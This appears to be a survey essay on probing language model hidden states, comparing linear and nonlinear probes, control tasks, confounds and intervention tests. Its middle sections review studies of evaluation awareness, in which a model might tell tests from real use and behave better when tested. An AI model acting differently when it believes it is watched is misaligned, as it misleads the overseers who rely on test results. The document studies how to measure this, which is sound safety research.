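*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for its main experiments because a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own. In its preliminary tests on directions and angles, nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers did best.

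Lee and Kondor showed that a nonlinear probe can predict a property that the model never computed. They paired subjects with verbs from different sentences and tested whether probes could predict whether each pair agreed in number, as "cats" and "run" do. The model had processed the sentences separately, so only the probe could have compared the subject with the verb. Lee and Kondor first trained linear probes to read each word's grammatical features from the model's hidden states. In the language model Pythia-410m, a weighted sum of these probes' scores predicted agreement with an AUROC of 0.755. A probe that could also multiply two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.955.

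### Control tasks and selectivity

An MLP can also do well by memorising labels for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their ordinary task was to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the first layer of ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "run" might be labelled an adverb throughout. They drew common tags more often, so that the mix of labels resembled the real one.

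The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on other sentences, which mostly contained words from the training set. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
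|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP outscored the linear probe by only 0.1 points. The linear probe memorised a good deal, but the MLP could memorise far more, so its advantage is poor evidence of nonlinear encoding. Reducing the MLP to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not improve selectivity, although it was then the most popular way to restrain MLP probes.

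The linear probe handled 45 classes well because it computes one weighted sum per class and chooses the highest, so having many classes doesn't by itself require an MLP. Sarfati and colleagues used an MLP to distinguish 13 books, but an MLP's success at such a task is evidence that the model encodes style nonlinearly only if a linear probe does clearly worse on the same books.

The two probes also made different errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP separately detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun, then combined them. If so, the MLP was computing a category that the model did not represent for these words.

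MLPs were more useful for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, scoring 92.3% compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe that used products of the two words' coordinates. But the MLP also scored 93.0% on the control task, so it is hard to say how much of its advantage came from the hidden states.

Selectivity measures memorisation of words, so it can't rule out that a probe has computed the property from other features. For properties of whole prompts, the random labels also have to be assigned to something that recurs across prompts. If every prompt were different and had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new prompts, and every probe would look selective. For authorship, a researcher could give each novel a random label, then train and test the probe on different passages from the same novels. The control accuracy would then measure how well the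 probe recognises individual books.

### How large is the gap in current models?

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared the two kinds of probe in 25 models and six languages. They predicted a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They defined the linear separability gap as

gap = selectivity of the MLP − selectivity of the linear probe

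The gap was mostly negative for both properties. Li and Subramani conclude that an MLP's extra capacity tends to fit spurious correlations rather than linguistic structure.

This fits the results for inflection, where linear probes usually scored above 90% and an MLP added little. The main English exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Halfway through that model, selectivity was 0.647 for the MLP and 0.589 for the linear probe. But the MLP's accuracy was slightly lower (95.6% versus 95.9%), so it was more selective only because it did worse on the control task. Higher selectivity therefore needn't mean that the MLP extracted more information about the property.

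The lexeme results are harder to interpret. At the same depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe scored 61.0% and the MLP 90.1%, but their selectivities were 0.117 and 0.096, so accuracy on the control task must have risen from 49.3% to 80.5%. Li and Subramani take this kind of result as a sign that some of the extra accuracy comes from memorisation.

However, the lexeme task is very similar to the control task. A word's form almost always determines its lexeme, so a probe that can identify the form can memorise either the real or the random label. Better access to the word's identity would raise both scores. The MLP's 29-point gain may therefore mean that the model encodes word identity in a form that a linear probe can't easily use, even though selectivity fell slightly. In Turkish, the gap was positive in several model families, especially for lexemes.

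For some properties, linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally accurate. Kim and Lee reported an average gap of less than one point for language identity. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, an MLP probe for the truth of medical answers scored an average of 0.037 AUROC higher than a logistic probe. The authors conclude that the signal is mostly linear, partly because the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. The small average difference supports this conclusion, but checking whether intervals overlap is a weak test. Both probes classify the same questions, so comparing them question by question would detect smaller differences.

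### A feature hidden from linear probes

In 2026, entrants to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* had to find a feature that a small network did not represent linearly. BlueDot had trained the network to predict eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. After one of the network's layers, seven features each lie along a single direction.

Entrants compared linear probes with MLPs on that layer's 64 coordinates. In one solution, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on seven of the eight features. On the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP scored 0.987.

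The reason is that the network also encoded countries along the direction it used for food. Along this direction, texts that mention a food lie on the positive side of zero, and other texts lie on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, while texts without one lie farther out on both sides. No single threshold can separate texts with a country from texts without one, but the squared distance from zero predicts the country label with an AUROC of 0.976. Mentions of food and countries were statistically independent, so the data did not force this arrangement.

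This is good evidence that the network itself stored the feature in a nonlinear form. The final layer received only information that had passed through this layer, and it identified countries about 96% of the time. A linear probe also easily found the feature one layer earlier and one layer later.

An MLP probe can also succeed at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes the property. Suppose the model in the irony example represents both the wording and the event by layer 10, but compares them only at layer 15. An MLP would succeed at layer 10, while a linear probe would succeed only from layer 15. Someone who used only MLPs would therefore place the comparison five layers too early.

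A gap can also come from the way the researcher defines the labels. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. At first, only nonlinear probes could predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked well when each square was labelled as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, which is another exclusive-or. The nonlinear probes had been computing colour from these two facts. It is therefore worth trying other labels before concluding that a property has a curved encoding.

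### Why linear probes are the usual starting point

The main argument for linear probes is that a later stage could extract the property with only a weighted sum. This fits how language models work. After a rescaling step, attention and feed-forward steps both begin by computing weighted sums of the hidden state's coordinates, and the output layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum.

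But this doesn't show that models must store properties linearly. A feed-forward step is itself an MLP, usually much wider than a probe, and it applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sums. It could therefore extract a curved property within a single layer, as the next layer of BlueDot's network did.

Some theoretical work also addresses when linear structure is not specific to one model. Two models can assign every text the same next-token probabilities while having different hidden states. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. One example appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to each text and sorts the texts by whether the model's most likely next word is "yes" or "no". The property is linear in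 the paper's sense if a hyperplane divides the hidden states of the original texts, without the question, into the same two groups. The theorem covers the vector that the model compares with its output weights, so it does not extend to the middle layers, which many probing studies examine.

A stronger claim, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that models generally encode information linearly. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give one formal version, in which the hidden state is a sum of vectors for separate concepts:

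h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

They point out that such a sum can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, because the order of addition makes no difference. They propose instead that the model combines each item with its position or grammatical role:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Here f is the vector for an item, r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can still recover the item in each role.

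Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". A linearly transformed version of the formula explained over 60% of the variance in the hidden states of three language models, and linear probes derived from it performed about as well as ordinary trained ones. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the hidden states have more structure than a simple list of concepts.

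Some features take more than one direction to represent. A research summary from IAIFI, an institute for physics and AI, describes work finding that language models place the days of the week and the months around circles and use the circles to do calendar arithmetic. No single direction can represent a circle, but linear probes can still identify each day. If the seven days are evenly spaced, they form the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can cut off any one corner, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. The puzzle's country feature is harder for a linear probe than a day on a circle because its positive examples lie between two groups of negative examples.

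### How complex should a nonlinear probe be?

Lee and Kondor offer a theoretical answer. They show that if two models always produce the same output scores, then under certain conditions their final hidden states are related by an affine map, h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a shift. A property should not seem accessible in one of these models and inaccessible in the other. They therefore require that any score a family of probes can compute in one set of coordinates is also available in the other. Linear probes meet this condition, because

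w·(Ah + t) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·t + b)

which is again a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant.

They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the trivial family that always scores zero, the only families that meet both conditions are those consisting of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are those of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of two coordinates, which is enough for the irony example.

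A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates would have about 8.4 million weights, so Lee and Kondor mostly use smaller ones built from products of a few weighted sums. In the agreement experiment, one of these smaller probes also did better than a full quadratic probe, which overfitted.

The theorem is a weaker argument against MLPs than it may seem. MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units can also compute the same functions after a change of coordinates, because their first layer can absorb A and t. They fail only the definition of shallowness, because training changes their hidden units, so the units are not a fixed list of functions. The symmetry is also exact only at the final layer, and in practice a penalty on large weights makes even a linear probe depend on the coordinates. Polynomials still have a practical advantage, because researchers can raise the degree one step at a time to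 find how many features the probe has to multiply together.

### What each pair of results supports

The table applies when both probes use the same hidden states and the same training and test split. A probe "succeeds" if it clearly beats a suitable baseline on held-out examples.

| Linear probe | MLP | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A weighted sum can extract the label. If the scores are close, there is no sign of a further nonlinear signal. |
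| Fails | Succeeds | The hidden states contain enough information to predict the label, but a weighted sum can't extract it. The model may store the property in a curved form, or the probe may compute it from other features. |
| Succeeds | Fails | A weighted sum can extract the label. The MLP probably had too few examples, too few hidden units or poor training settings. |
| Fails | Fails | These probes did not find the property with this much data at this layer and position. It may still be present. |

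An MLP can perform worse than a linear probe because greater flexibility does not guarantee better training. At the last layer of Llama-3-8B, Li and Subramani's linear probe identified 74.9% of lexemes, while their MLP identified only 56.8%. The MLP had just 64 hidden units with which to distinguish all the lexemes.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that both probes failed when it tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represents spatial relations in the state of a caption's final token. On the paper's measure, the MLP scored at most 0.214 in the early layers. The same MLP scored 0.218 on word counts alone, and a linear probe on word counts scored 0.359. Neither hidden-state probe reached 0.359 at any layer.

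The paper concludes that the final token's state loses the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly. The linear and nonlinear probes both extract less from that state than a linear probe extracts from the words, but this can't show that the information is gone. CLIP also processes captions with causal attention, so if the injectivity theorem extends to it, the final state still determines the whole caption in exact arithmetic.

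Even fairly flexible probes can miss information that is present. Lee and Kondor built artificial tasks, each requiring a polynomial of a certain degree, from 2 to 8. On every task, probes one degree too low performed at chance, while probes of the right degree scored at least 98.5%.

A probe can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as too few training examples, too strong a penalty on the weights, or the wrong layer or token. A researcher can check for some of these by training the same probe, on the same number of prompts, to predict a property the hidden states are known to encode, such as language. If that probe fails too, the experiment was probably too weak to find anything. If it succeeds, the original property is probably harder to extract than language, though the hidden states may still encode it.

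## Is the probe reading the property or something that goes with it?

Two sets of prompts rarely differ in only one respect. For example, test questions are often multiple choice and ordinary requests are usually informal, so a probe can separate them by format alone. Format is a confound here, a feature that differs between the classes along with the property under test. High held-out accuracy doesn't rule out this problem if the held-out prompts have the same confound.

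Researchers have encountered this problem when studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere, which would make the results misleading. Several studies have used probes to look for this ability in hidden states. Two more, both from 2026, suggest that these probes' scores depend heavily on the prompts' format and the experimenter's choice of wording.

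### Format or purpose

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's format and purpose separately. The test questions in test format came from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K), and the ordinary requests in casual format came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For ordinary requests in test format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For test material in casual format, she used the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

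A standard probe trained only on the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT requests, as in earlier work. A balanced probe trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both were logistic probes on the last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of each group as "evaluation":

| Prompts | Format | Label | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
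|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Casual | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Test | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions followed the format in every group. Averaged over the four groups, the probe was right 51% of the time, as expected if it detected only format.

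Neither length nor tone explains this result. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the ShareGPT requests to those of the benchmark questions, and when the language model made ShareGPT requests sound academic without changing their structure, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. One problem was that some of the first rewrites included an answer. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of that version as evaluation, compared with about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers.

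### Did the balanced probe learn the purpose?

Devbunova concludes that the balanced probe learned to recognise the context of a prompt once format stopped being a useful cue. The design doesn't establish this, because the training and test prompts came from the same four groups. A probe that learned to recognise MuTual, the three benchmarks, ShareGPT and the rewriting model's style would get the same scores without representing purpose.

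Geometry is another reason to expect high scores. If each group forms a tight cluster, the probe only has to divide four points into two pairs. A hyperplane can divide four points in general position in any way when the space has at least three dimensions (Cover's count), and these hidden states have thousands.

A simple control would be to train a probe with the benchmark questions and original ShareGPT requests in one class, and the MuTual turns and rewritten requests in the other. The prompts in each class would share only whether their format suits their purpose, which a model has little reason to track. If this probe also scored near 98%, the balanced probe's success would be no evidence that the model represents purpose.

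The perfect score on MuTual is a little suspicious. The opening turn of a dialogue, on its own, contains hardly any sign that it belongs to a test, so a probe that identifies every such turn has probably learned the style of MuTual dialogues.

Devbunova tested both probes on new sources, using 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. If the label means "comes from a test", the balanced probe was wrong every time. But a real person with bad intentions might type many of these prompts, so the text may contain nothing that marks them as tests. Devbunova also notes that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found the opposite. Their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as evaluations, and probes for the same property should not disagree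 this completely.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models and examined the models' own classifications instead of their hidden states. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Nayan and colleagues accept that the balanced probe found a genuine signal, and infer that models encode more about context than they express. They may be right, but one would also expect the models to do poorly if the prompts contained little evidence of their purpose and the probe had learned to recognise the sources.

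### One method, 36 wordings

Two other studies used probes to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested, with conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models and found no consistent increase. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose, fell and rose again as size increased.

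Both used the method of Nguyen and colleagues. They fitted a difference-of-means probe to prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then scored other prompts along its direction. The scoring set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. A model's score is

max over layers ℓ of |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|

so a direction that ranks the prompts backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly.

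The method does not specify how to word the contrasting prompts. Noël wrote six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each introduction was followed by the same tasks, so the two sides of a pair differed only in their introductions. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows scores for one test introduction, in which supervisors monitor the session, paired with three ordinary-use introductions. The last column is the correlation between the scores and the logarithm of the parameter count.

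| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness appears to grow with size under the first framing but shrink under the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

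Correlations over four models are very unstable, so some of this range could be noise. For example, the strong negative correlation in the last row comes entirely from the smallest model. Noël points out that even if every slope were pure noise, all six test framings would show both signs with probability 0.83. Splitting the scoring prompts into halves and computing each pair's slope on both gives better evidence. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the halved number of prompts, so a pair's slope is mostly reproducible on new prompts. However, both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that the slope would be similar in another family.

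The experiment also explains why wording has so much influence. Averaging over many tasks removes what is specific to each task, but the introduction is the same every time, so its content remains. The agent framing mentions a multi-step job and a waiting user, and the chat framing mentions privacy and an ordinary day, so the direction includes those details along with the contrast between testing and use.

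Directions from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged 0.37. Random directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero, so the 36 directions share something. Noël attributes 27% of their variance to a common component. That component may be the model's representation of being tested, but a single pair of introductions can't isolate it.

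### What more wordings buy

Noël used generalizability theory to measure how well the scores support comparisons between models. Psychologists developed this method for measurements that depend on the choice of questions or raters. It divides the variance in the scores among its sources. Stable differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

The reliability of a comparison between models, using k pairs of framings and n blocks of scoring prompts, is

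Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models after averaging over framings and prompts, σ²_mw measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, σ²_mi measures how much they change with the scoring prompts, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that any other choice of framings and prompts would give the same comparison. The formula leaves out framing effects that raise every model's score equally, because they don't change the comparison between models. They would matter for estimating a model's absolute level.

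A researcher can reduce the error from framings only by adding framings, and likewise for scoring prompts. If the variance between models is set to 1, Noël's estimates imply a σ²_mw of about 46 and a σ²_mi of about 3.4. With one pair of framings and unlimited scoring prompts, the reliability is 1/(1 + 46), or 0.02. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of prompts, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. Collecting more test prompts, the usual way to improve a benchmark, would therefore achieve almost nothing here.

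Noël recommends about nine pairs of framings for a reliability of 0.8, a common standard. That figure assumes the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the variance measured on the Qwen2.5 models, the formula gives more than 180 pairs, even with unlimited scoring prompts. For the OLMo-2 family, where differences between models accounted for 13% of the variance, the estimate from its own data was ten pairs.

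The share of variance between models may be small, at 0.8%, because the instrument is poor or because the models hardly differ. If all four Qwen2.5 models encoded evaluation equally well, even a perfect instrument would attribute none of the variance to the model. Averaged over all 36 pairs, the models' scores span only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published scores. The 0.8% is therefore not a general measure of how much such probes reveal about a model. The finding that the framing changes which model scores highest is stronger, because it would undermine a comparison based on one framing even if the models did differ somewhat.

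Besides the wording, the published descriptions left out details of the analysis such as which tokens to average and how the file encodes line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that varied such details and all fit the descriptions. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, the line-break encoding alone reversed the sign of a main result.

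### A scoring set that word counts can sort

The scoring set has the same confound that Devbunova found. Its testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its deployment prompts are real users' requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts and got a held-out AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted testing, and words such as "write" and "me" predicted deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so the length baseline that Nguyen and colleagues used would have missed most of the confound.

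This means that any direction related to format can score well on this set without representing evaluation. It doesn't show that word counts beat the probes, because the word-count classifier was trained on the labels of the scoring set, while the probe directions came from other prompts.

It also weakens another result. Nayan and colleagues trained logistic probes on prompts from this set and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewriting made the models' answers much worse. They concluded that the probes detect more than surface form. But a rewrite that preserves a multiple-choice question's meaning may well keep its options and much of its vocabulary. Running the word-count classifier on the same rewrites would show how much of the surface difference survived.

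Noël tested what a direction with no content would score by taking the contrasting prompts Manek had released and randomly swapping the labels within each pair before averaging the differences. For four Qwen2.5 models, each with two prompt formats, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published score for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. Only one model beat the content-free directions by two standard deviations under the first format, and two different models did so under the second.

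The content-free scores are high partly because the statistic ignores the sign and takes the best layer, both of which turn random variation into a positive score. The large surface difference between the two classes accounts for the rest. The comparison shows that these scores are weak evidence that the models represent evaluation, though they may still do so.

### Which published claims survived

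Noël could reanalyse the two studies of model size because both had released their data. Chaudhary and colleagues' finding that scores rise with size held up. Picking the best of many layers inflates every score, but by similar amounts in small and large models, so subtracting the inflation lowered the correlation with size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

That was the only correction Noël could apply to their data. Testing content-free directions would have required running all 15 models, and the study still rests on one set of contrasting prompts. The scoring set also leaves open another explanation, that larger models separate multiple-choice questions from ordinary requests more cleanly. Chaudhary and colleagues had also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because those models did not follow the trend. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under 18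 of the 36 pairs.

Manek's main claim, that larger models represent evaluation in earlier layers, held up less well. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model but only 3% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one. But the AUROC hardly varies among the top layers, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the scoring prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and up to 83% in the worst. The depth at which models represent evaluation may shift with size, but the position of the best layer is too unstable to show it.

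Noël's main estimates are limited to four models in one family. One person wrote the framings and varied them deliberately, so they aren't a sample of what researchers would naturally write. In the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, the correlations again took both signs, but 67% and 83% were positive, which hints that scores may tend to rise with model size after all. A researcher with one pair of framings would still find a negative correlation about a third of the time in Qwen3 and a sixth of the time in OLMo-2.

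### Probes that fail on new sources

Another way to expose a confound is to test the probe on a source where the confound is absent or different. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this in *False Sense of Security* (2025) with linear and other probes for malicious requests. The main probe, an SVM, was at least 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Its accuracy fell by as much as 99 percentage points on new datasets.

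A drop that large can be misleading because each new dataset contained only one class, so a probe with a good direction but a badly placed threshold could score close to zero. The results suggest that more than the threshold was wrong. A probe with a good direction should still flag malicious requests more often than harmless ones, but in one case the probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.4% of the malicious requests in AdvBench and 5.4% of the harmless ones in a dataset called Dolly.

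Wang and colleagues then used matched prompts to look for the cause, and found that the probe had relied heavily on how requests were phrased. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench. After GPT-4o rephrased those versions to change their structure as well, the probe flagged only 4%.

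Language proficiency is a closer relative of style. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay had a grade on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on seven models to predict the grade, and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

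κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the number of essays with true grade i and predicted grade j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring the distance makes an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one.

They compared the probes with a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. In one experiment the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. In the other, they held out each collection in turn:

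| Test essays | Average probe | Surface baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| Held-out collection | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The collections differ in their mix of grades as well as in language and topic. In the Italian one, 775 of the 806 essays have a grade of A2 or B1. In one of the English ones, 373 of 488 are B2 or higher. A probe could therefore predict the grade fairly well by detecting the collection rather than the quality of the writing. Holding out a collection removes that advantage, and linear probes then lost about 70% of their lead over the baseline. Nonlinear probes also lost most of theirs.

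The hidden states may still contain a general representation of proficiency despite this result. The collections graded their essays differently. Some averaged the scores of three raters, one converted pairwise comparisons by a crowd of judges into scores, and another used the level of the student's course. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of these grades. Kappa also tends to be lower when most essays in a test set have similar grades, which may be why the surface baseline fell as well. Comparing the probe with the baseline is more informative than looking at the drop in kappa alone, because these difficulties affect both the probe and the baseline.

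### Counting only the excess

If surface features account for part of a probe's accuracy, it seems natural to subtract that part. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, defines the excess at layer ℓ as

Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_nuis

where BA_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, and BA_nuis is that of a classifier on surface features. The features include character sequences, length, punctuation, averaged input embeddings, and how predictable the text is to a separate model. Braun's aim was to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training.

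WikiMIA, a common test set for detecting training data, shows why a baseline is needed. It compares Wikipedia text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. Braun's surface classifier reached about 0.86 on it without access to the model under test, because the two sets cover different events.

But Braun found that the subtraction fails as a test, because adding features to the surface classifier to make the control more thorough can produce false positives. In simulated data where the hidden states contained nothing beyond a surface difference, the false positive rate should have been about 5%. It was 3% when the surface classifier had 96 features, the same number as the hidden states had coordinates, but 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the classifier harder to train on a few hundred examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and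 the probe seemed to find something beyond the surface difference.

Hewitt's part-of-speech example showed that subtraction can hide information that a representation adds. Braun's simulations show that subtraction can also make a representation appear to add information when it adds none. The researcher should therefore give the surface classifier as much tuning and as many training examples as the probe, and check that adding features doesn't lower the classifier's held-out score.

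Braun's alternative compares layers with one another. It weights each layer's accuracy so that the weights add up to zero, which cancels the surface score exactly:

Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_nuis) = Σ w_ℓ BA_ℓ

Braun tests whether probe accuracy changes with depth in a particular way. Surface information can also become easier or harder to extract with depth, so Braun subtracts the pattern found when a probe separates two groups of texts that the model has supposedly never seen. The procedure worked in simulations, but on real models the estimate of that pattern varied more than the chance results it was meant to be compared with. When Braun accounted for this, the p-value of one result rose from 0.0075 to 0.07.

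A more basic obstacle to using the method for non-factual properties is Braun's requirement that the two sets be indistinguishable from the text alone. This is possible in principle for training data, because whether a model has seen a passage is not a feature of the passage. But style, language and tone are features of the text, so by the data processing inequality no probe could beat the best possible text classifier. For these properties, an "excess" can only mean an advantage over a particular list of surface features, which the researcher should publish with the score.

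### Designing a stricter test

The most direct remedy is to cross the property with each suspected confound. If a dataset contains equal numbers of formal and casual prompts with each label, a probe that detects only formality will score 50%. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes passed an even stricter test, in which the training data linked the confound, sentence probability, to the wrong label. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination helps explain failures. Devbunova's standard probe failed, averaging 51%, and its accuracies on the four combinations show why.

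Crossing requires prompts for combinations that rarely occur naturally, and making them can introduce a new confound. In Devbunova's data, a language model had rewritten only one of the four groups, so its phrasing marked that group. Having the same model rewrite all four would remove this cue. Each combination should also contain several sources, with some held out for testing. If the balanced probe had been trained on MMLU and MuTual and had then recognised questions from an unfamiliar benchmark in both formats, its success would have been much harder to explain as source detection.

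When a small edit can change the property, matched pairs remove differences in topic and source. Heidari and colleagues built their direction from such pairs, which contrasted a real user with an AI evaluator. This edit changes both whether the speaker is evaluating the model and whether the speaker is human. Adding a human evaluator and an AI user would separate the two. But their test prompts were unmatched benchmark questions and chat messages. At several layers, mainly in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the benchmark questions as more like ordinary use than the chat messages. A matched training set therefore needs a matched or crossed test set.

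Noël's experiment shows why each contrast also needs several wordings. Noël recommends pairing every wording of one side with every wording of the other and publishing every score, because an average would hide how much the scores differ. The report should also include the score of a content-free direction under the same procedure, and details such as token selection and prompt formatting.

Passing on new sources is stronger evidence than failing on them. To pass, a probe must have relied on something that the old and new sources share. That could still be a confound, but each source that differs in other ways rules out some candidates. A failure has more possible causes, including a misplaced threshold or labels that mean something slightly different in the new data. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy helps to identify a misplaced threshold, and having the same people label a sample from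 every source helps with inconsistent labels.

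## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Information that a probe extracts from a hidden state may have no effect on what the model writes. The probe learns to predict the researcher's labels from that state, whether or not later layers use the same information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes. Such changes have had large effects when the property was the language of a text, smaller effects when it was truth, and no effect for some other properties that probes predict well.

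### Properties that a task cannot use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a copy of the network trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

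Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Chance is 50%, so the hidden states still contained some information about tense, even though it didn't help with the task.

In an artificial version of the task, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

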